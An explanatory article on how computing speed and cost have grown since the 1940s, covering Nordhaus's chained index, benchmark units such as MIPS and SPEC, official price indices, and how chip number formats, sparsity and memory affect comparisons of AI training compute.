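# Growth in computing speed since the 1950s, how it compares with other technologies, and what it implies for AI training compute

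## What is being measured, and how growth rates are read

Computers have become faster and cheaper almost continuously since the first electronic machines of the 1940s. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) estimated that the improvement since 1945 averaged 45 percent a year, far above the productivity growth of any other good or service on record. Developers build modern AI systems by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of examples. For the leading language models, that number has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI.

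These two numbers can't be compared directly. The 45 percent is growth in how much computing a dollar buys. The fivefold growth is in the total computing used for one project, which a developer can also raise by spending more. Nordhaus also states his figure as a logarithmic rate, and most people would write the same growth as 57 percent.

### Operations, and operations per second

The usual unit of calculation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Floating point works like scientific notation. The computer stores a fixed number of digits plus an exponent, so it can handle 0.000031 and 31 million with the same relative accuracy. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) also includes subtraction and division, and the EU AI Act's *Article 3* includes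 any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. These differences hardly matter for AI, because training consists overwhelmingly of multiplications and additions. Many chips, however, multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, counts that step as two FLOP, and counting it as one would halve the reported total.

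FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures speed, while a FLOP count measures an amount of work. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introductory series on the subject, compares the number of operations in a task to the distance of a trip, where the travel time depends on the vehicle.

Mistaking a speed for a total is probably the most common error in this subject, and the spelling makes it easier, since many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the plural of the amount. For example, one figure for the human brain is about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, though this is a guess and other guesses differ from it by large factors. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Dividing this total by the brain's speed gives ten million seconds, or about 116 days of one brain's activity. An argument in online discussions overlooks the difference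 in units and concludes that the training used ten million times as much computing as a brain. The petaflop/s-day is also easily mistaken for a speed, but it is the total work that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes in a day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just as a kilowatt-hour is the total energy that a one-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour.

### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a very long formula that turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Training starts from more or less random values. The computer runs an example through the formula and compares the output with the right answer. It then works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced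 the error, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this with many more examples. The examples are the training data, which the EU AI Act defines as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters".

A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done to train it, measured in FLOP. It grows with both the number of parameters and the number of examples, because each example requires arithmetic for every parameter. By convention, the figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out the many trial runs developers make along the way, and *Transformative AI and Compute* warns that the full cost of development can differ a good deal from that of the final run. The figure also excludes inference, which is the use of the finished model to answer questions.

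### Four quantities

It helps to keep four things apart:

- the speed of one machine, in FLOP/s;
- computation per dollar, or price-performance;
- computation per unit of energy, in FLOP per joule;
- the total computation in one training run, in FLOP.

A faster computer does not always cost less per calculation. Nordhaus gives the example of Blue Horizon, an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002. It ran at 1,700 billion FLOP/s, far faster than any desktop computer, but cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell personal computer. Speed and price-performance also grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys only about 37 times more performance. Using the factor of 200 as the fall in the price of computing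 would overstate that fall more than fivefold.

"Per dollar" has two meanings. Epoch AI divides a chip's speed by its purchase price. Nordhaus spreads the cost of the machine over its hours of use and adds running costs to get the price of a calculation. The two measures usually change together, but a change in electricity prices or in how long machines last affects only Nordhaus's.

A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are equal. For the planned second phase of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI lists 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second (on 16-bit numbers) and a power capacity of 1,564 megawatts. That comes to about 880 billion operations per joule.

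Training compute behaves differently from the other three, because it can grow with no change in the hardware at all. Suppose a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a real job. A developer runs 1,000 of them for 30 days, which is 2.6 million seconds:

1,000 chips × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

The next year the developer runs 10,000 identical chips for 90 days. If the larger cluster works as efficiently as the smaller one, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times as much as before. Each chip has the same speed, price and power use as it did the year before, and the developer's bill has also gone up thirtyfold.

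Developers have both used more chips and trained for longer. Google trained one network on 800 chips in 2016, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 in 2024 (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Speed can also rise while the total amount of computation stays the same. GPT-3's original training run took two weeks, and Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, the predecessor of the Memphis site above, could repeat it in under two hours, which is at least 168 times the speed.

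### Converting growth rates

A steadily growing quantity is multiplied by the same number every year. Call that number the annual growth factor, g. Someone who knows g can work out every other way of stating the growth:

- the ordinary rate is g − 1, so a factor of 1.57 is 57 percent a year;
- the logarithmic rate is ln g, the natural logarithm of the factor;
- the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g;
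- the growth in orders of magnitude per year is log₁₀ g, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by a factor of gᵗ in t years. It doubles when gᵗ = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / ln g, and multiplying by 12 gives the doubling time in months. For training compute at 5× a year, the doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI's dashboard gives each trend as a factor, a doubling time and a number of orders of magnitude, and the formulas reproduce all three.

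| What grows | Annual factor | Ordinary rate | Logarithmic rate | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at 2 percent a year | 1.02 | 2% | 1.98% | 35 years | 0.009 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 49% | 40% | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Computation per dollar since 1945 (Nordhaus) | 1.57 | 57% | 45% | 1.5 years | 0.20 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 150% | 92% | 9 months | 0.40 |
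| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5 | 400% | 161% | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

Ordinary and logarithmic growth rates are practically the same at 2 percent, but they differ substantially at the rates seen in computing. Nordhaus prefers the logarithmic form because it avoids numerical problems when growth is fast. It also treats rises and falls alike. If computation per dollar grows at a logarithmic 45 percent, the price of a calculation falls at a logarithmic 45 percent. In ordinary terms, computation per dollar rises 57 percent and the price falls 36 percent, which a careless reader could mistake for two separate findings.

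Nordhaus's own papers seem to contain an example of the confusion between ordinary and logarithmic rates. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), a working paper, put the growth of computer power from 1940 to 2001 at 55 percent a year, while the published article of 2007 put it at 45 percent since 1945. The estimate probably barely changed, because an ordinary rate of 55 percent equals a logarithmic rate of 44 percent. The next draft, also titled *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), supports this reading. It equated a one- to five-trillion-fold improvement since 1900 with growth of 30 to 35 percent a year. Over a century, those improvements work out to 32 to 34 percent a year in ordinary rates and 28 to 29 percent in logarithmic rates, so only the ordinary rates fit.

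The choice between ordinary and logarithmic rates matters over long periods because growth compounds. Over 70 years, an ordinary rate of 2 percent a year, which is respectable for a whole economy, multiplies the starting value by 1.02⁷⁰, or about 4, which is two doublings. A logarithmic rate of 45 percent multiplies it by e^(0.45 × 70), or about 50 trillion, which is some 45 doublings. Treating the 45 percent as an ordinary rate would give 1.45⁷⁰, or about 200 billion. That result is too small by a factor of about 240, but the error is easy to miss because the number is still huge.

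### Charts and trends

A chart with a linear axis hides most of the history of growth this fast. Suppose a chart one metre tall shows a quantity that grows at a logarithmic 45 percent a year and reaches the top edge today. Its value ten years ago is 11 millimetres high, and its value twenty years ago is about a tenth of a millimetre. Earlier values can't be distinguished from the baseline, and the curve seems to shoot up in the last few years whatever period one plots.

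A logarithmic chart solves the problem by giving equal ratios equal height, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from a million to ten million. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and an upward bend means that growth has sped up. Each order of magnitude is a factor of 10, so growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for 5.7 years adds up to about 4, or a factor of 10,000. This is Epoch AI's rough figure for the growth in training compute since 2020.

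A logarithmic scale also makes large errors look small. Nordhaus reports that estimates for the earliest machines disagree by as much as a factor of three, but his chart of computing power since 1850 spans fifteen orders of magnitude, so an error of that size moves a point by only about 3 percent of the chart's height. This is harmless when reading a trend over 150 years but matters for a claim about one particular machine.

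Growth in a single year can also differ greatly from the long-run trend, so it is a mistake to treat one year's factor as the trend. The 49 percent annual growth in AI chip performance per dollar is an average over twelve quarters, from 2023 to 2025, and it came in spurts as buyers moved to new generations of chips. Epoch AI's data show that chips bought in 2024 gave 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. Over ten years, the 2024 rate would multiply the computing a dollar buys by 8, the 2025 rate by about 650, and the fitted trend by 54. The trend itself is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, which compounds to between about 22 and 160 times over a decade.

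Annualized growth rates become less reliable as forecasts when they are measured over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI programs that write and run software), valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Twelve such doublings would multiply use by 4,096 in a year, but this figure is useless as a forecast even though the conversion is correct.

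## Putting machines from different decades on one scale

To calculate a growth rate in computing speed, we have to measure the older and newer machines in the same unit. But nobody can time a 1909 adding machine, a 1950s IBM mainframe and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, on the same job. The adding machine could do little except add, the mainframe ran payrolls and physics problems, and the H100 mostly multiplies large tables of numbers.

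Chaining comparisons gets around this. Suppose machine B does one job 10 times as fast as machine A, and machine C does a harder job 20 times as fast as B. C then counts as 200 times as powerful as A, even though A can't do the harder job at all. The result depends heavily on B. If B is unusually bad at the harder job, C gets too high a rating, and so does every later machine in the chain. Nordhaus built such a chain from 253 devices, starting with a clerk using a pencil and ending with the personal computers of 2006.

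### From the pencil to the test suite

On Nordhaus's scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two of them in 80 seconds has a computing power of 1. For the early machines, Nordhaus mostly compared addition times. In a trial that Burroughs published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which was six times as fast. Where a machine couldn't multiply, Nordhaus assumed that its user multiplied by repeated addition.

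The speed rating of an abacus depends on its user. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus operator added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus infers that an abacus used by a champion had about four and a half times the power of hand calculation. Japanese licensing examinations from the 1950s suggest that abacus users with the lowest licence were only about 10 percent faster than someone with a pencil.

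Electronic computers differ in more than the speed of addition. The roboticist Hans Moravec defined a machine's power as the amount of information it delivers per second. As Nordhaus prints it, the formula is:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

Memory is measured in bits, and word length is the number of bits the machine handles as one unit. The denominator is the average time per operation when a program does seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator represents the information each operation delivers. Memory has little effect on it because the formula uses only the logarithm of memory. A machine with 32-bit words and a million bits of memory has a numerator of about 42, and doubling the memory raises that to 43. The formula's main advantage is that it needs only facts that are available for almost every computer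 since 1940. It leaves out the quality of the software and the work of comparing numbers, jumping to another part of the program, and reading and writing data.

Kenneth Knight, who worked at the RAND Corporation, published a more detailed measure in 1966. His formula was:

power = 10¹² × M / (calculation time + input-output time)

M = [(word length − 7) × memory × w / (32,000 × 29)]ⁱ

Here memory is the number of words, and w is 1 for machines with a fixed word length and 2 for the others. The two times, both in microseconds, are how long a machine takes to do a million operations and how long it sits idle during them, waiting for input or output. A machine with 32,000 words of 36 bits has M = 1. The exponent i is one half for scientific work and one third for commercial work, so quadrupling the memory doubles the scientific rating and raises the commercial one by about 59 percent.

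Knight measured the mix of operations in real programs by tracing about 15 million operations from more than 100 scientific problems and over a million from nine commercial programs. On simpler machines, 72 of every 100 scientific instructions were logic, branching and moving data, and 18 were floating-point additions, multiplications or divisions. A FLOP count would therefore have been a poor summary of a 1950s scientific program, although it describes AI training well.

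The mix also affects how machines compare. Knight rated the IBM 704 at 10,670 operations per second for scientific work and the IBM 705 at 734, a ratio of nearly 15. For commercial work, he rated them at 3,785 and 2,087, a ratio of 1.8.

Knight's measure covers input and output, which Moravec's ignores, but it leaves out software, reliability and ease of use. Its treatment of memory is subjective, because Knight found no way to measure the effect and asked 43 engineers, programmers and other experts for their opinion. Knight found that the computing power of scientific computers rose with rental cost raised to an exponent of 1.92, so doubling the rent bought about 3.8 times the computing power. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), which counts some 30 machine characteristics behind the ratings, reanalyses his published data and gets an exponent of 3.56,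 or nearly 12 times the computing power. The post concludes that one of the two analyses contains a big mistake.

Some printed versions of these formulas contain errors. Nordhaus's 2007 article shortens Knight's formula and omits the exponent on memory, so four times the memory would give four times the power. Nordhaus's 2002 draft puts a square root over the whole fraction, so a machine twice as fast would score only 41 percent higher. The draft also has a different version of Moravec's formula, with the full word length and a factor of 0.05. It applies this version to a machine that should rate one million units, but the result is about 32 million. These errors probably have little effect on the growth results, since Nordhaus took ratings for early computers from Knight's own studies. For anyone reusing the formulas, it is safer to calibrate them on a machine whose rating is known than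 to trust the printed constants.

For later computers, one common unit was MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A computer that executes 10 million instructions in two seconds runs at 5 MIPS. Nordhaus's 2002 draft compares this to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute. A division does more work than an addition, and an instruction on a 64-bit word does more than one on a 16-bit word. Two machines may also need different numbers of instructions for the same job.

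In practice, the "MIPS" ratings of the 1980s and early 1990s measured a computer's speed relative to the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer that by convention was rated at exactly 1 MIPS. Testers ran a short program called Dhrystone and divided the computer's score by the VAX's. On one version of Dhrystone the VAX scored 1,758, so a computer that scored 175,800 was rated at 100 MIPS. Nordhaus estimates that the VAX was about 150 million times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, which makes the 100-MIPS computer about 15 billion times as powerful.

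The last links in the chain are suites of real programs. The best known come from SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. The 2000 edition had 26 tasks, including compressing files, playing chess, recognising faces and simulating a car crash. SPEC replaces the suite when computers outgrow it, and scores from different editions aren't comparable. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) connects the 2000, 2006 and 2017 editions using reference machines that had scores in more than one.

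Coyle and Hampton also had to choose between two kinds of score. A "speed" score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time. The two are proportional for a processor with a single core (one unit that executes instructions). Since the mid-2000s, processors have improved mostly by adding cores, which helps them run many tasks at once but often doesn't make a single task faster. Coyle and Hampton find that growth in speed scores slowed after 2005, while rate scores kept growing at their earlier pace until about 2015. Whether progress slowed in 2005 therefore depends on whether the user runs one task or many at once. Their sample consists mainly of high-end servers, so the findings may not apply to phones or home computers.

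### Does the chain hold?

Nordhaus checked the chained index against a direct timing of one computer. His colleague Ray Fair ran a small program on a 1.7 GHz Dell machine, which did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and 1 trillion additions in 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, these times correspond to a computing power of 4.7 × 10¹¹ times hand calculation, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained index. Spread over some sixty years of changing tests, this gap amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

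This is reassuring, but the check is weaker than it looks. Based on the timings alone, with seven additions for each multiplication, the Dell needed about 0.35 nanoseconds per operation and a person needed 16 seconds. That makes the machine 46 billion times as fast, which is a tenth of the published figure. The remaining factor of ten apparently comes from the formula's terms for memory and word length, so the agreement is partly between two conventions. The check also doesn't cover chess or crash simulations. Still, an error of a factor of ten, spread over sixty years, would change the growth rate by less than 4 percentage points a year, compared with Nordhaus's rate of 45 percent a year.

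Absolute levels are less reliable than growth rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out that the vertical axis of a cost chart in Nordhaus's 2001 working paper seems to be mislabelled, by a factor of around ten million compared with other sources. This doesn't affect the slope of the line, but prices read off the axis could be wrong by that factor.

Different tests can also give different results for machines of the same year. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared two suites of everyday PC programs, WorldBench and SYSmark98, on the same 30 machines from December 1998 to November 1999. The suites ranked the machines in largely the same order, but performance per dollar rose at a logarithmic rate of 24 percent a year on WorldBench and 38 percent on SYSmark98. The gap appeared even for individual programs such as Excel, and the publishers of the tests couldn't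 explain it.

With only eleven months of data, the standard errors are 19 and 22 percentage points, so neither rate is a good estimate of progress in PCs. The difference between them is probably better measured than either rate, since both tests used the same machines and prices.

A longer comparison shows a larger disagreement. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew at 52 percent a year on WorldBench and 62 percent on Nordhaus's own index, with standard errors of only 2 and 3 percentage points. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies performance per dollar by about 180 and the second by about 490. The two series used different machines, which may account for part of the gap. SPEC and WorldBench agreed almost exactly (67 and 66 percent) on seven machines in the mid-1990s. None of these suites weights its tasks by economic importance, so when they disagree, it is not clear which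 is more accurate.

### Why official computer prices fell more slowly

Government statisticians face a related problem when they ask how much cheaper computers have become. The usual solution is a hedonic price index. The statistician estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as memory or disk size, and uses those values to separate improvements in the product from changes in its price. Nordhaus instead tracks the price of a fixed amount of computing. The results are far apart:

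| Price index, after inflation | Period | Logarithmic fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals, US Bureau of Economic Analysis | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| Personal computers, US Bureau of Economic Analysis | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
| Personal computers and workstations, US Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
| Semiconductors, US Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
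| Computing power, Nordhaus | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
| Computing power, Nordhaus | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

Over 35 years, a price falls by a factor of about 700 at the first rate and about 50 million at 50.7 percent a year.

Part of the reason is that component lists are a poor guide to performance. An index that the Bureau of Labor Statistics designed in 1999 accounted for clock speed, memory, disk size, and whether the computer came with speakers or a fax modem, but it included no test of how fast the computer performed any task. According to Coyle and Hampton's summary, Nordhaus also objects that hedonic regression fixes a set of characteristics and treats their effects as linear, even though the features that matter keep changing.

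The larger reason, Nordhaus argues, is that computers now do much more than calculate. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. The rest paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and so on, which got cheaper more slowly. If, say, a quarter of a computer's value is calculation that gets cheaper by 50 percent a year, and the rest gets cheaper by 10 percent, the computer as a whole gets cheaper by 20 percent. The semiconductor index fits this explanation because it covers only chips and fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's.

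The index based on the price of the whole computer is the right one for measuring what a household gets for its money, while the index based on the price of computing is better for working out the cost of a large calculation.

Nordhaus's price assumes 10 percent interest and 10 percent depreciation a year, and 2,000 hours of use, roughly an office worker's year. On those assumptions, a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before running costs. A chip in a data centre can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, and for a chip that does, assuming 2,000 hours would overstate the purchase cost per hour more than fourfold.

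Nordhaus thinks his index, if anything, understates the fall in the price of computing. An index based on addition alone would show nearly the same growth, because computing power rose at almost the same rate as addition speed from 1900 to 1978. But nobody could have run a modern suite of programs in 1900 at any price, so an index based on the cost of today's tasks would start extremely high and fall much more steeply. Each benchmark contains only tasks that the computers of its time can do, so chaining benchmarks together leaves out the gains from being able to do new tasks.

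The argument seems right about new tasks, but other omissions make the direction of the overall bias less certain. The index leaves out the cost of software, which modern machines depend on far more than adding machines did. It also leaves out gains in reliability, portability and networking. Manufacturers can also tune a machine to a well-known test. Nordhaus suspects they did this with supercomputers, whose top speed rose from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in 1993 to 280,600 billion in 2006.

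### Peak speed and number formats

Specialised hardware makes a single rating even harder to defend. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when its special chips were calculating chess moves. The general-purpose part of the machine ran at about 1,000 MIPS.

AI chips are specialised in a similar way. Most of their arithmetic capacity is in circuits that multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The speed on a maker's data sheet is a peak, which the chip would reach only if all these circuits had new numbers to work on in every clock cycle. Real jobs fall well short of the peak, and the share they achieve is called utilisation. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each H100 delivered about 400 trillion FLOP/s out of a peak of 989 trillion, a utilisation of about 40 percent.

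The peak also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. A 64-bit format holds about 16 decimal digits, which matters in many scientific simulations, where small rounding errors can build up. A 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536 different values, and a 4-bit format only 16. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits to multiply, so a chip can process more of them per second. Neural networks still work well with the lower precision, especially if small blocks of numbers share a scale factor that keeps them within range.

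The choice of number format can affect a machine's measured speed more than years of hardware progress. Nordhaus uses a rough conversion of 475 units of his index per FLOP/s for supercomputers that ran a 64-bit test. By that conversion, the H100's 64-bit peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s would be about 3 × 10¹⁶ times the speed of hand calculation, and its 16-bit peak would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ times. The 64-bit figure is closer to Nordhaus's method, but the 16-bit figure better describes what an AI developer buys.

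Many headline figures also assume sparse data. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications if two parameters in every group of four are zero, which doubles the advertised speed. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. Developers normally train large models with dense data, where the chip can't skip anything, so the relevant speed is half that, or about 990 trillion FLOP/s.

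### Three generations of AI chips

Nvidia's specifications for three successive generations show how much these choices matter. The figures are peak speeds for one chip, in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of FLOP/s. All are for dense data except the higher of the two 4-bit figures for Rubin. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's preliminary specification of early 2026.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
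| H100 (2022) | 0.99 | 1.98 | none |
| Blackwell, as in the GB200 (2024) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 for training, 50 for running finished models |

In their lowest-precision formats, the H100, Blackwell and Rubin reach 1.98, 10 and 50 petaFLOP/s, so Rubin appears 25 times as fast as the H100. In a fixed 16-bit format they reach 0.99, 2.5 and 4, a gain of about 4 times, and in a fixed 8-bit format the gain is almost 9 times. Mixing sparse and dense figures can be even more misleading. Comparing Blackwell's 4-bit figure with sparsity, which is 20, to the H100's dense 16-bit figure suggests a gain of 20 times in one generation, but the like-for-like gain is 2.5 times.

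What counts as one chip has also changed. The H100 does its calculations on one large piece of silicon, while Blackwell and Rubin each join two in one package. Per piece of silicon, 16-bit speed only doubled between the H100 and Rubin.

Shorter number formats do give developers more training for their money if the resulting model is equally good. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, largely in 8-bit numbers and reported almost no loss of accuracy in smaller trial runs. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers while moving from the H100 to Rubin goes from 0.99 to 17.5, a gain in peak speed of nearly 18 times. The actual gain will be smaller, because training runs of this kind keep some sensitive calculations at higher precision.

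The case for 4-bit training is less settled. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text), mostly in a 4-bit format, and it performed similarly to a version trained in 8 bits. That is encouraging, but the model was small compared with frontier models, and Nvidia has an interest in the result. The figure of 50 for Rubin doesn't belong in a training comparison, since Nvidia gives 35 for training.

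Gains from smaller number formats also can't continue for long. Formats have halved from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, and only two more halvings would bring them down to a single bit. Extending a trend line that includes both steps as though such steps will continue will overstate future growth.

The same problem affects the H100-equivalent, a popular unit for counting different AI chips together. It is the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. Ten thousand Rubin chips are about 40,000 H100-equivalents for 16-bit arithmetic and 88,000 for 8-bit, so the unit is ambiguous without a stated number format. It also leaves out everything that affects performance except peak arithmetic speed.

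### Memory, networks and supercomputer rankings

Arithmetic circuits are often idle until data arrives. An H100 can read or write about 3.35 trillion bytes per second in its main memory. To sustain 989 trillion FLOP/s, it has to do about 295 operations for every byte it moves.

When the chip adds two long lists of 16-bit numbers, it reads four bytes and writes two for each addition, so memory limits it to about 0.56 trillion additions per second, less than a tenth of a percent of its peak. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows can run much closer to the peak, because the chip uses each number many times. It takes about 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, which is at most about n/3 operations per byte. When n is about 900 or more, memory need not be the bottleneck. Training a large model consists mostly of such multiplications, which is a big part of why it can reach 40 percent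 of the peak. Producing text for a single user reuses each parameter far less, so a chip with faster memory can be the better buy even if its peak speed is lower.

Large training runs also have to move data between chips. In a typical cluster, an H100 sends data to chips in other servers at about 50 billion bytes per second, some 67 times slower than it reads its own memory. Developers arrange the work so that chips calculate while data is in transit, but the chips usually still spend some time waiting, so a thousand chips seldom do a thousand times the work of one.

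A supercomputer's measured speed can differ greatly between a favourable test and an unfavourable one. The TOP500 list ranks machines by LINPACK, which solves a large dense system of equations in 64-bit numbers and, like AI training, reuses data heavily. A newer test, HPCG, solves equations in which almost all the coefficients are zero, as in many physical simulations. It does little arithmetic on each number, so the machine spends most of its time fetching data.

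In the June 2025 rankings, El Capitan, a US government machine in California, reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on LINPACK, 1.74 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG, and 1.67 × 10¹⁹ on a third test, which allows shorter number formats for most of the work. Its highest speed was nearly 1,000 times its lowest. The choice of test can also change which machine ranks higher. Japan's Fugaku had about a third of the LINPACK speed of the American machine Frontier but was faster on HPCG.

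LINPACK and the lower-precision test are probably the better guides for AI training, and HPCG for many kinds of scientific simulation, but none of them is a substitute for timing the actual job.

### Checking a published comparison

- Is the number a speed, a total, or a speed per dollar, and does it describe a chip, a package or a whole system?
- Do both machines use the same number format? If not, can the job in question really run in the shorter one?
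- Do both figures assume dense data?
- Are both speeds peaks, or did someone measure both on a real job? A measured speed against a peak flatters the machine with the peak.
- What does the test spend its time on, and is that arithmetic, memory or the network?
- If the comparison chains several tests, which machines link them, and does another choice of test change the growth rate?
- If there is a price, does it cover the chip or everything around it, and how many hours of use a year does it assume?

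## Reading the record of computing speed and cost, 1940s to 2026

Nordhaus estimates that computing in 2006 was 2.05 trillion times as fast as hand calculation in 1850, and that the price of a calculation, after inflation, had fallen by a factor of 7.1 trillion. The working time needed to pay for a calculation had fallen even more, by a factor of 73 trillion, because an hour's wage bought about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850.

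Over 156 years, these factors equal logarithmic growth rates of 18 to 21 percent a year, but nearly all the growth came after the mid-1940s. Before then, calculating machines sold well but did not get much faster. Manufacturers had built about 8,200 of them by 1900 and about 910,000 by 1920, yet the median machine of 1900–1939 was only 18 times as fast as a person with a pencil. Nordhaus found that 1944 was the year that best separated slow growth from fast, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

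The table gives Nordhaus's medians for the machines of each period. Costs are for a million units of calculation, which would take a person a million seconds, or 278 hours, by hand. The growth rates are logarithmic and measure the change from the row above.

| Period | Computing power (hand = 1) | Growth per year | Cost of a million units (2006 dollars) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1 | | 458 | |
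| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 6.2% | 146 | 3.8% |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 2.4% | 92 | 1.1% |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 19.0% | 26 | 5.3% |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 47.2% | 0.76 (corrected) | 38.9% |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 44.0% | 0.034 | 42.7% |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 24.9% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 31.1% |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 7.9% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 28.8% |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 53.7% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 74.2% |
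| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 36.7% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 60.6% |

The published article prints the 1950s cost as 7.64E+01, or $76.40, which would mean that the cost of calculation tripled after the 1940s. The article's reported decline of 38.9 percent a year requires a cost of $0.764, so the exponent is almost certainly a misprint. The article also gives each cost in working hours, so dividing the dollar cost by the hours gives the hourly wage used in the conversion. That wage is about $8 for the 1940s and $12.50 for the 1960s. For the 1950s, it is more than $1,000 using the printed cost and about $11 using the corrected one.

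The same check reveals a second misprint. The article gives the 1980s figure in working hours as 3.27E-05, which implies a wage of $1.45. That is a tenth of the 1970s wage, so the exponent should be −06. Neither error affects the growth rates, but both will mislead anyone who copies the medians.

### The weak 1970s and 1980s

A median also depends on which machines are in the sample. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, median computing power only doubled and median memory halved, from 4.1 million bits to 2.05 million. Small, cheap machines probably made up more of the sample in the 1980s, since computers of a given type surely didn't lose half their memory. The median computing power for the 1980s equals that of the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer from 1977.

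This problem should affect cost per calculation less, because small machines also have low prices. Nordhaus fitted a trend to the costs of 235 machines and let its slope change every ten years. The cost of computing fell by 45 percent a year in 1945–55, then by 43, 36 and 22 percent a year in the next three decades, 74 percent in 1985–95 and 61 percent after that. The 1975–85 slowdown still appears in the cost data, and Nordhaus left its cause an open question. At 22 percent a year, a dollar buys about 9 times as much computing after ten years, and at 74 percent about 1,700 times as much.

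Nordhaus names 1945–55 and 1985–95 as the periods of fastest progress, which agrees with the median speeds. Measured by cost, though, progress was also faster after 1995 than in 1945–55.

### From valves to printed circuits

A digital computer is a large network of switches, and its speed depends on how fast they switch and how many work at once. The relays of the early 1940s switched by moving a metal contact, which takes thousandths of a second. A valve, or vacuum tube, controls a stream of electrons with no moving parts, so it can switch in about a millionth of a second. The US Army's ENIAC, unveiled in 1946, had about 18,000 valves. Valves explain most of the jump in median computing power from 18 to 1,670. Cost fell less than fourfold over the same interval because the new machines were enormous, used a great deal of power and often broke down when a valve burned out.

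Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and manufacturers began using it in computers in the mid-1950s. A transistor does the job of a valve in a small piece of solid material, produces less heat and fails far less often. From the 1950s to the 1960s, the speed of the median computer rose by a factor of 25 and the cost of calculation fell by a factor of 23.

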